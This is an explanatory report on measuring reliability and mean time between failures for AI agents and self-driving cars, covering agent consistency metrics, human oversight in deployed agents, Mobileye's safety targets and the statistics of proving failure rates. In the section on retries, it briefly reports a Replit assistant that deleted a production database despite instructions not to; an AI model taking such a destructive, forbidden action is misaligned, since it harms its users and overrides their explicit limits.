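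Each measure produces a score from 0 to 1. For outcome consistency, the researchers take the share p of successful runs on a task, calculate (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, while five successes or five failures score 1. Robustness is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity.

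The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left out safety so that a good average could not hide rare, severe harm. The score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The researchers concluded that reliability had lagged behind accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

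This conclusion depends on their definition of reliability. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1 for outcome consistency. If a better version succeeds three times out of five, its score drops to 0.04, even though it fails less often. The researchers intended their measures to be separate from accuracy, so the overall score can stay flat while the number of failures falls. The scores also don't include operating time, so they can't be converted into an MTBF.

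The evidence is narrow because each benchmark used only one software setup to connect the model to its tools. Readers of the paper's first version, published in February 2026, found a mistake in the calculation of outcome consistency. The researchers corrected it in the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and added models released after the first version.

### How companies make agents usable

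Agent developers also struggle with reliability, which they named as their main challenge in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study first released in December 2025. The researchers define reliability as consistent correct behaviour over time. They surveyed 306 people who build agents, focusing on 86 systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. The systems covered 26 fields, including finance, technology and healthcare.

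They dealt with it mostly by restricting what agents do. In 68% of the deployed systems, an agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 99% chance of completing each step has a 90% chance of completing ten steps, but only a 37% chance of completing a hundred. If a person corrects any errors after every ten steps, those errors do not accumulate.

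Human involvement went well beyond these interruptions. About 92% of the systems served people rather than other software, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because errors there did less harm. In addition, 66% allowed responses to take minutes or longer, which gave agents time to produce better answers for work such as preparing insurance approvals.

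Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks and studied deployed systems, so their sample provides little evidence about agents that companies abandoned. They collected their data between April and November 2025, and newer models may run for more steps. The survey also didn't measure how much each restriction reduced failures.

### Retries, review and unnoticed errors

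Retrying can make an agent much more reliable than it is on a single run. If each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall chance to 99%. Retries worked for nearly all of Gray's print-queue faults. They don't help with a task the agent always fails, and they require a check that detects failure and a way to undo the damage. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Running the task again would not have restored the data.

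When a person reviews an agent's work, MTBF measures the agent and the reviewer together, as it does with a supervised car. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 5% wrong. If a reviewer catches 45 of the 50 errors, five reach customers. The mean time between failures that customers experience is ten times longer than it would be without review, although the agent has not improved. Rabanser and colleagues therefore argue that an agent with a 90% success rate can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

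Reviewers could save time by checking only the answers in which an agent has low confidence. This works only if the agent reliably has low confidence when it is wrong, an ability that did not improve on GAIA. Otherwise, reviewers have to check every answer or accept that they will miss some errors.

Unnoticed errors make the measured mean time between failures (MTBF) too long. A failed disk or a stalled car is usually obvious, but an agent can complete every step and return a plausible wrong answer. If users notice and report only half of its failures, the MTBF calculated from their complaints is twice the true value. Automated tests can also miss failures. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automated scoring.

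An operator can still calculate a useful failure rate for an agent with a fixed job. For a customer service agent, this might be the number of wrong refunds per 1,000 requests, estimated from a random sample of completed cases that people check in full. The sample would include errors that nobody had reported and reflect the requests the agent receives. The operator would need a new count after changing the model, since a newer model could break a working agent. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running for this reason.

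## How reliable must a self-driving car be before consumers can own one?

Unlike a wrong refund, a crash can't be reversed, so a company that sells self-driving cars has to decide how rarely a car must fail before its owner can stop watching the road. Mobileye has proposed numerical answers. When Yoshida (2022) reported on its plans, no other carmaker, sensor company or chip designer was willing to discuss a target mean time between failures.

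### Why Mobileye puts MTBF first

According to Yoshida, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, argues that a system with a shorter mean time between failures (MTBF) than the average human driver is Level 2, and that one with a longer MTBF can be Level 4. Many people in the industry think instead that the two levels differ mainly in their operational design domain. Shashua's argument is a proposal about when companies should release a system, rather than an interpretation of SAE International's levels.

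Shashua's argument depends on who is responsible for the driving. In a 2024 interview with the Associated Press, he said a company cannot let a driver work on a smartphone and then hold that driver responsible for a crash. He concluded that the system's own MTBF must be much longer than a human's.

Recent products support his view that the levels are not distinguished by the range of roads a car can drive on. Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro can drive door to door through a city, but it is a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise, as DeMattia explains in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel and needs no supervision, but it operates only in parts of a few cities.

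The two properties are still connected, because a company can lengthen a car's MTBF by keeping it off difficult roads. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, Waymo started with a high MTBF in a narrow domain, while Tesla started with a wide domain and an MTBF of 5 to 10 hours. The Tesla figure cannot refer to injury crashes, because they would then happen thousands of times as often as they do with human drivers. It more likely refers to mistakes that a driver had to correct.

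A system can also be too reliable for a person to supervise well, but not reliable enough to drive alone. Suppose a car makes a mistake that would injure someone once per 5,000 hours. An owner who drives an hour a day would need to intervene about once in 14 years, so they would have little reason to stay alert. But without supervision, the car would injure people ten times as often as a human driver with an MTBF of 50,000 hours. *Defining a New Taxonomy for Consumer Autonomous Vehicles* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2023) recommends that supervised systems include technology that monitors the driver's attention.

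### How long do people drive between crashes?

The figure of 50,000 hours comes from Shashua's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* (Mobileye, 2020). He started with 3.2 trillion miles of driving a year in the United States, about 6 million accidents with injuries, and an average speed of 10 mph. Dividing the miles by the speed gives 320 billion hours of driving, or about 53,000 hours per injury accident, which he rounded down. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a paper from Mobileye's parent company, Intel, uses the same figure.

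Two of the inputs appear to be wrong. Six million is about the number of all police-reported crashes, not injury crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives a total of 6.18 million, of which 1,676,700 caused injuries but no deaths, 36,297 were fatal, and the other 72% damaged only property.

Shashua's figure of 10 mph is too low for a national average. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found that drivers covered an average of 31.1 miles in 60.4 minutes a day in 2024, which is about 31 mph. His figure might suit a crowded city centre, but he applied it to the whole country's mileage.

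These errors almost cancel out. The low speed makes the driving hours about 3.1 times too high, and the injury crash count is about 3.6 times too high. With the 2024 figures, 3.294 trillion miles at 31 mph take about 106 billion hours. Dividing by 1.713 million injury and fatal crashes gives an MTBF of about 62,000 hours. Shashua's figure is a reasonable estimate for injury crashes, although his inputs do not support it.

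The table shows how much the human MTBF depends on severity, speed and the unit counted.

| Crashes counted | Miles per crash | Hours per crash at 10 mph | Hours per crash at 31 mph | Hours per vehicle involved at 31 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, including unreported | 251,000 | 25,000 | 8,100 | 4,600 |
| Police-reported | 533,000 | 53,000 | 17,000 | 9,700 |
| With injury or death | 1.92 million | 192,000 | 62,000 | 34,000 |
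| With death | 90.8 million | 9.1 million | 2.9 million | 1.9 million |

The top row uses estimates from the National Safety Council, a US non-profit, and the others use NHTSA's. The intervals in the last column are shorter because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. That column is the right comparison for a company that counts every crash involving its cars. If the company counts only crashes its cars cause, the per-crash figures are a closer comparison, since a collision between two cars is often one driver's fault.

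Other papers use different human benchmarks. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has Mobileye co-authors, assumes a severe accident every 100,000 hours. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) assumes at most one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres (155 million miles), which is 1.7 times the US distance in the table. The benchmark also changes over time. CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* reports NHTSA's early estimate of 36,640 deaths for 2025, about 6.7% fewer than in 2024.

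### What a fleet does to a small risk

If N cars each drive h hours a day, the expected number of failures per day is N × h / MTBF. For 100,000 privately owned cars that each drive an hour a day, an MTBF of 50,000 hours means two failures a day, and an MTBF of 10 million hours means one every 100 days. Shashua's own calculation was for robotaxis that drive five hours a day.

| MTBF | Multiple of 50,000 hours | 100,000 private cars, 1 hour a day | 100,000 robotaxis, 5 hours a day |
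|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hours | 1 | 2 a day | 10 a day |
| 500,000 hours | 10 | One every 5 days | One a day |
| 5 million hours | 100 | One every 50 days | One every 10 days |
| 10 million hours | 200 | One every 100 days | One every 20 days |
| 50 million hours | 1,000 | One every 500 days | One every 100 days |

Companies are planning fleets of this size. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* reports on one such plan.

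An owner who uses a self-driving car for an hour a day will use it for 3,650 hours in ten years. If the car has an MTBF of 50,000 hours, the owner has about a 7% chance of a failure in that time. If the MTBF is 10 million hours, the chance is about 0.04%. The manufacturer of the less reliable car would face two failures a day, even though most owners wouldn't have one in ten years.

Shashua accepts that it would be "a huge achievement" for society if every car were ten times better than a human driver, but argues that a fleet operator could not bear an accident every day, financially or publicly. He therefore sets 1,000 times the human MTBF as the minimum for large fleets, and describes even one accident a quarter as nerve-wracking. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, he had written in Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that society expects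 automated vehicles to meet a higher standard than human drivers.

Shashua's argument is about what a company can survive, not what would prevent the most injuries. By his figures, human drivers covering the same hours as the robotaxi fleet would have ten injury crashes a day. Cars ten times better would have one, so waiting for cars 1,000 times better could mean many injuries that could have been prevented. The public may still refuse to accept a daily crash from one company's software, but Shashua offers no evidence of how many crashes people would tolerate.

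The 1,000-fold target also makes sense only for crashes that the system causes, because even a perfect driver can be hit from behind at a red light, and automated cars will share the road with human drivers for years. The human benchmark must therefore count only crashes that the human driver causes.

Shashua converts 50 million hours to roughly 500 million miles, which again assumes an average speed of 10 mph. At 31 mph, the distance would be 1.55 billion miles. He admits that driving even 500 million miles as proof would be unwieldy.

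### Targets in aviation, hardware and European law

Other safety targets use similar numbers, but they count different events.

| Target | Hours per event | Event counted |
|---|---|---|
| *MTBF Model for AVs* | 1 million to 10 million | A collision |
| *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* | 10 million | A sensing failure that could stop the car following its safety rules |
| EU indicative value for automated driving | 10 million | A death |
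| Shashua's 2020 target | 50 million | An accident from a perception failure |
| ISO 26262, strictest hardware rating | 100 million | A random hardware failure that violates one safety goal |
| Aviation guidance | 1 billion | One catastrophic failure condition |

Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) applies to each type of failure that could destroy an aircraft. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, so regulators set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then divided that limit among an assumed 100 or so types of catastrophic failure, which gave one per billion hours for each. Comparing a whole car with the one-per-billion figure is therefore misleading, because that figure covers only one type of failure.

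ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, rates hazards from A to D. For D, the strictest rating, it sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that violate a given safety goal. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives the same number as a limit for road vehicles and argues that an image classifier needs a maximum failure rate too. But ISO's target does not cover a classifier that misreads a sign, because that is a systematic failure, which the standard addresses through measures applied during development. In an example in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), one requirement is rated B, and engineers must apply the measures for that rating to every requirement derived from it.

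The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours. This value is based on European accident data, so it is closer to the safety record of human drivers than to a standard many times stricter. In the United States, 39,254 people died in about 106 billion hours of driving in 2024, or one per 2.7 million hours, which is nearly four times the European value.

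A target number of hours between crashes is much easier to meet if it counts only fatal crashes than if it counts every crash that injures or kills someone. US drivers have about 47 crashes with an injury or death for every fatal crash. If a car kept that ratio and had one crash with an injury or death per 10 million hours, it would have a fatal crash only once per 470 million hours.

Some researchers would go further. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* divides the human rate of fatal accidents it uses by between 20 and 1,000, partly because perception is only one source of risk, which allows no more than one fatal accident per 5 billion to 250 billion kilometres. By contrast, *MTBF Model for AVs* quotes Germany's transport ministry as requiring less harm than human driving causes, without specifying how much less.

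### What changes when a private person owns the car

The owner's role affects who is liable for a crash. Shashua told the Associated Press that the supplier and the carmaker share liability when an eyes-off system is driving. A robotaxi company can include the cost of crashes in its fares, but a carmaker remains exposed to that cost for years after selling a car.

The roads a car can handle also matter, because a robotaxi company can refuse a trip on a difficult road, while an owner wants to reach a particular workplace. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz therefore consider an eyes-off system useful only if it can handle freeways at up to 80 mph, including the ramps. They criticise a limit of 40 mph because the driver would have to take over whenever traffic sped up, and each handover adds risk. Tesla's robotaxis mainly use low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla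 names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Their crash record would be weak evidence of how safely they could handle a motorway commute.

Private ownership also changes who helps when a car gets stuck. In Mobileye's scheme, an eyes-off car still has a qualified driver in the seat, who can deal with a blocked road or a police officer directing traffic once the car has stopped. A robotaxi relies on a remote operator. The Cybercab has touchscreen controls for moves at up to 2 mph, according to an investor's summary in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To “Select Customers” For Personal Use* (2026). An owner could use them to move a stranded car out of a gateway, but would need outside help to get it home.

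Robotaxi companies can clean and inspect their cars on a schedule, but private owners might not. According to the summary of Tesla's terms, the owner is responsible for charging, general cleaning and insurance, and only Tesla or an authorised provider may add wraps or window tint or change the wheels. The car can drive itself to a service centre, which may make owners less likely to put off repairs. As with disk drives, an MTBF measured under one standard of care may not hold under another.

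A consumer car also has to be cheap. Robotaxi companies can spread the cost of sensors over many paid trips, whereas Mobileye aimed in 2022 to add less than $5,000 to the price of a private car. A consumer car manufacturer may therefore need a longer MTBF on a wider range of roads than a robotaxi company, with less expensive equipment.

### Eyes-off cars in late 2026

On 13 November 2026, Tesla began inviting selected customers to order a Cybercab for personal use. It costs $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription, according to Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers*. Levin's *Tesla Opens Self-Driving Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990* says the Cybercab could be the first Level 4 car that individuals can own. Other companies have announced eyes-off systems that keep a driver's seat and controls.

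| Car or system | Status in November 2026 | Where it should drive itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Cybercab | Taking orders; deliveries due from December, starting in Austin | Parts of five cities in Texas and three in Florida |
| Other Tesla models | Unsupervised driving planned for the second quarter of 2027 | Tesla's robotaxi zones |
| Mobileye Chauffeur, for Volkswagen Group | Production planned for early 2027 | Highways first |
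| Volkswagen in China | Testing a Level 3 system in Hefei; deliveries planned for 2027 | Roads covered by its test permit, for now |
| General Motors, on the Cadillac Escalade IQ | Planned for the 2028 model | Highways first |

Fakti's *Tesla launches Cybercab sales, but with a small catch* (2026) lists the Cybercab's cities and notes that Tesla can change the zones. Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026) reports the Chinese tests, and Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) covers General Motors' plan. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz described the Level 3 systems reaching the market in 2023 as working only on freeways, at up to 40 mph and without lane changes.

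Announced dates often slip. In 2022, Mobileye expected consumer cars that could drive themselves everywhere by 2024 or 2025. In 2024, Shashua expected nine models with Chauffeur, a highway system, to launch in 2026. By late 2025, Mobileye was planning to start producing eyes-off systems in early 2027.

The Cybercab is going on sale with little public evidence of its MTBF. Tesla reported that its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026. That is about the average distance between US crashes with an injury or death, far too little to show that the robotaxis are several times safer than human drivers. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on 4 September, but it covers whether a car without a steering wheel or pedals complies with vehicle standards, not how often its driving system fails.

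### Why an average is not enough

A self-driving car that only matched the average human driver would probably be more dangerous than a sober, careful driver, because the average includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers accounted for 30% of US road deaths in 2024. Without those crashes, the death rate would fall from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles, if total mileage stayed about the same.

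Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, make a similar objection. They add that society also expects human drivers to avoid reckless behaviour, whether or not it leads to a crash. They conclude that a high MTBF is critical but not sufficient, and propose two principles:

- The system's overall MTBF should be at least as good as human statistics.
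- The system should eliminate unreasonable risk, and its provider should disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

The first principle sets a much lower numerical minimum than Shashua's 1,000-fold target from 2020. The second covers failures that an average can hide. Suppose an eyes-off car always crashes when another vehicle cuts in at a certain angle, and such a cut-in happens once per 10 million hours. The car could meet a target of 10 million hours even though an engineer could reproduce the crash on a test track every time. In their 2023 article, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reject such reproducible errors and accuse developers who tolerate them of trying to "hide behind statistics". They argue that a car should be able to change lanes in an emergency even if it never does so in normal driving.

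No developer could comply with a ban on every reproducible error, because it would cover nearly every software fault. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that it is hard to define rigorously where unreasonable risk begins, and their proposal lets the provider decide. Disclosure would allow a regulator or court to challenge that decision, but only if someone outside the company has the expertise and data to do so.

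For driving decisions, Mobileye uses a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which calculates safe distances by assuming the worst behaviour from other road users within agreed limits. Mobileye says a car following these rules will never cause an accident, which would make the MTBF of its driving decisions infinite. This guarantee depends on how the model defines causing an accident, and it applies only while the assumptions hold, so the car can still hit a pedestrian who behaves in a way they exclude.

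An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. In 2024, 62% of people killed on US roads were inside cars, trucks, buses and other enclosed vehicles, and 38% were outside them, including pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. If automated cars halved deaths inside vehicles but increased deaths outside them by half, total deaths would still fall by 12%. This would be an improvement under a single target for total deaths, so a regulator that wanted to protect pedestrians would need a separate target for them.

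## How much operation without failure would prove the target?

The most direct way to check whether a car meets a target of one failure per 10 million hours is to run cars long enough to rule out a higher failure rate. If the rate is constant, the exponential formula gives the driving time required.

### From a target to a test

Let λ be the highest failure rate that a regulator will accept. A car that fails at exactly this rate has a probability exp(−λT) of running for a time T without a failure, and a worse car has a lower probability. If the regulator wants an unacceptable car to have at most a 5% chance of passing, T must be long enough to bring exp(−λT) down to 0.05. For any confidence level C, the condition is exp(−λT) = 1 − C, and solving for T gives

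T = −ln(1 − C)/λ.

For 95% confidence, the cars must run for about three times the target MTBF without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. The multiple is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.69 for 50%. Several cars can share the hours if they run the same software in the same conditions.

| Target MTBF | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | 100 test cars, day and night | 100,000 private cars, 1 hour a day |
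|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hours | 150,000 | 2 months | 1.5 days |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 34 years | 10 months |
| 50 million hours | 150 million | 171 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 3,400 years | 82 years |

Testing 100 cars for two months could show that they match Shashua's figure for human drivers, but showing that they meet his 1,000-fold target would take 171 years. A fleet of 100,000 private cars could test that target in about four years, but in the meantime their owners would be relying on cars of unproven reliability.

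The confidence level means that an unacceptable car would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a car that has passed is acceptable also depends on how likely it was to be acceptable before the test, so it may not be 95%. Good cars can also fail. A car with twice the target MTBF has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and a car with ten times the target has a 74% chance. A developer therefore needs a car much better than the target to be fairly sure of passing.

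### Why RAND's figures run into billions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to miles. If a car has a probability R of driving one mile without a failure, its probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C gives n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R). For rare failures, −ln(R) is almost equal to the failure rate per mile, so this is the same formula as before.

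In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3.00 by that rate per mile, 0.0000000109, gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Under the same model, a test that allows one death needs 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, using three human benchmarks.

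| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the benchmark, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

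The second row is larger because estimating a failure rate precisely requires observing many failures. If a tester observes x failures, the random error in the count is about √x, so the relative error is about 1/√x. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.96 times that, so reducing it to 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, failures. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The safer the cars are, the further they have to drive before the tester sees that many deaths.

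The distance in the third row is longer still because the test must distinguish two similar rates. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance can easily shift either number by ten or so. At 5 billion miles, the safer cars would have only a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. At 11 billion miles, they would have an 80% chance. For cars that are only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

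A large improvement is much easier to detect. Cars ten times safer than human drivers would have a 92% chance of passing the 435-million-mile test that allows one death. But passing would show only that they were safer than human drivers. Showing that they were ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock call their figures optimistic. They treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and one study suggests that official records miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. A comparison that allowed for these uncertainties would need more miles. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish how often automated cars kill or injure people, but that it could feasibly establish how often they crash.

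Other published distances vary widely. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a Mobileye paper, estimates that a car would need to drive 30 million miles to show that it matches the human rate of fatal accidents per hour. At RAND's death rate, 30 million miles without a death gives only 28% confidence. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* mistakenly equates 10 million hours at 30 mph with 30 billion miles, when the product is 300 million. The paper calls 30 billion miles infeasible for even the largest fleet, but 10,000 robotaxis could cover 300 million by driving 30,000 miles each. Driving for 10 million hours, the paper's target MTBF, without a failure would give only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take about 900 million miles.

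### The limits of testing at one failure per billion hours

Software engineers had faced the same problem in aviation two decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That implies an MTBF of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Ten thousand computers running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and the researchers noted that such equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten copies. For the more common target of one failure per billion hours, a single computer would have to run for about 340,000 years without failure to show with 95% confidence that it met the target.

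Reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers fix faults, can still require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after they had removed 23 faults. But the last faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

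The obstacle is the number of cases engineers can test, not calendar time. If each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could show in 1.3 years that a system receiving one input a day meets the same target. A flight computer receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save little time. Simulation can supply extra cases for cars, but its value depends on how closely it resembles real driving.

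Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined whether other evidence could make up for too little failure-free operation. One kind is the track record of the company or method that produced the software. If the method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no agreed measure of similarity.

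A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence supports a somewhat stronger claim, but falls far short of demonstrating one failure per billion hours. They accepted that engineers might achieve such reliability, but argued that nobody would know until the product had been in service for a very long time.

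Regulators have dealt with this in two ways. The guidelines for airliner software specify development practices rather than a numerical failure rate for software errors, because the committee that wrote them judged that no available method could support such a rate with enough confidence. Britain's nuclear guidelines capped the reliability that a plant's designers could claim for safety-critical software at one failure per 10,000 demands, so the plant had to be safe even if its software was no more reliable than that. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a compromise in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

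### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to keep running. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. A prior distribution represents the starting beliefs by giving each possible rate a weight.

Suppose the observer has no information and gives every failure rate λ the same weight. The system then runs for t₀ hours without a failure. A system with rate λ had a probability exp(−λt₀) of doing so, so the weight of each rate is now proportional to exp(−λt₀). To make the weights add up to 1, the observer multiplies them by t₀. The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over these weights:

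P = ∫ exp(−λt) · t₀ · exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards.

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so with no prior information, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it would already need a billion failure-free hours. A 95% chance of surviving the next million hours requires 19 million failure-free hours.

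The result depends on which prior represents having no information. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives low failure rates more weight and raises the chance of surviving another t₀ hours from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can dispute such details, but point out that no reasonable prior closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing without failure that a system has even odds of lasting a million hours, engineers must have thought the odds were nearly even before the test.

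Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini reviewed their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that checks the answers mattered more than the number of cases. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on the need for engineers to state how confident they are that a system meets its target, taking into account doubts about the assumptions.

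They also denied having set a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. Many papers had cited them for such a limit, often one failure per 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and what engineers know about similar products.

The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain shows how a modest target can make testing useful. Its software had to shut down the reactor in an emergency, and was originally required to fail at most once per 10,000 demands. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one failure per 1,000 demands was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the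 reactor down. Regulators accepted the software on this basis, and later tests on realistic cases supported the revised figure with high confidence. For 99% confidence, such a test needs 4,602 demands without a failure, which is practical.

### How prior evidence can shorten the test

Before a car company begins road testing, it has usually inspected the design, run simulations and tested the parts. It is hard to give this evidence credit without exaggerating it. Standard Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, and an engineer supplying one will probably include assumptions that no evidence supports. When a test produces few or no failures, these assumptions can largely determine the result.

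Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a prior belief that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value, instead of a full prior distribution. Many distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once per 100,000 demands. The expert has said nothing about the other 1%, so in the worst case that 1% is the chance that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could therefore be as high as about 1%, a thousand times the expert's figure. Testing helps because it would immediately expose a system that always fails.

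Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. Let p be the death rate that the company must show it has not exceeded, and ε a much lower rate that its engineers aimed for. Before road testing, an assessor has confidence θ that the car achieves ε. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts a weight θ on the rate ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. Unacceptable cars close to the limit are the most likely to complete a test without a death, so they are the hardest to rule out. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car meets p is at least

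C = θ·exp(−εn) / [θ·exp(−εn) + (1 − θ)·exp(−pn)].

Solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε).

In the main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that, and the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car achieves ε. This starting confidence makes (1 − θ)/θ equal to 1/9, and a target of 95% confidence makes C/(1 − C) equal to 19. The logarithm of their product, 19/9, is 0.747. Dividing this by p − ε gives 69 million miles, which is a quarter of RAND's distance, or 206 million miles fewer.

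The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is acceptable needs only enough driving to reach 95%, while one who starts at 10% needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure. The two methods give about the same distance when the assessor starts at about 50%. Their "95% confidence" levels also differ in meaning, because only the Bayesian one is the assessor's own probability that this car is acceptable.

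So the important question is what could justify 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers before it has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car and does not use machine learning. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods and compare it with similar systems' records. Simulation results could add support. But Zhao, Robu and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), that nobody had solved the problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs for cars. The subsystem would also have to recognise when to stop, which is much of what makes driving difficult.

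In the same example, one death raises the distance this method requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while RAND's approach would require 435 million after one death. The increase is so large because the assessor's prior specifies that a good car has a death rate of ε or lower, but not how much lower. In the worst case, a good car would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not a good one. An assessor who could justify a more specific belief would need fewer miles.

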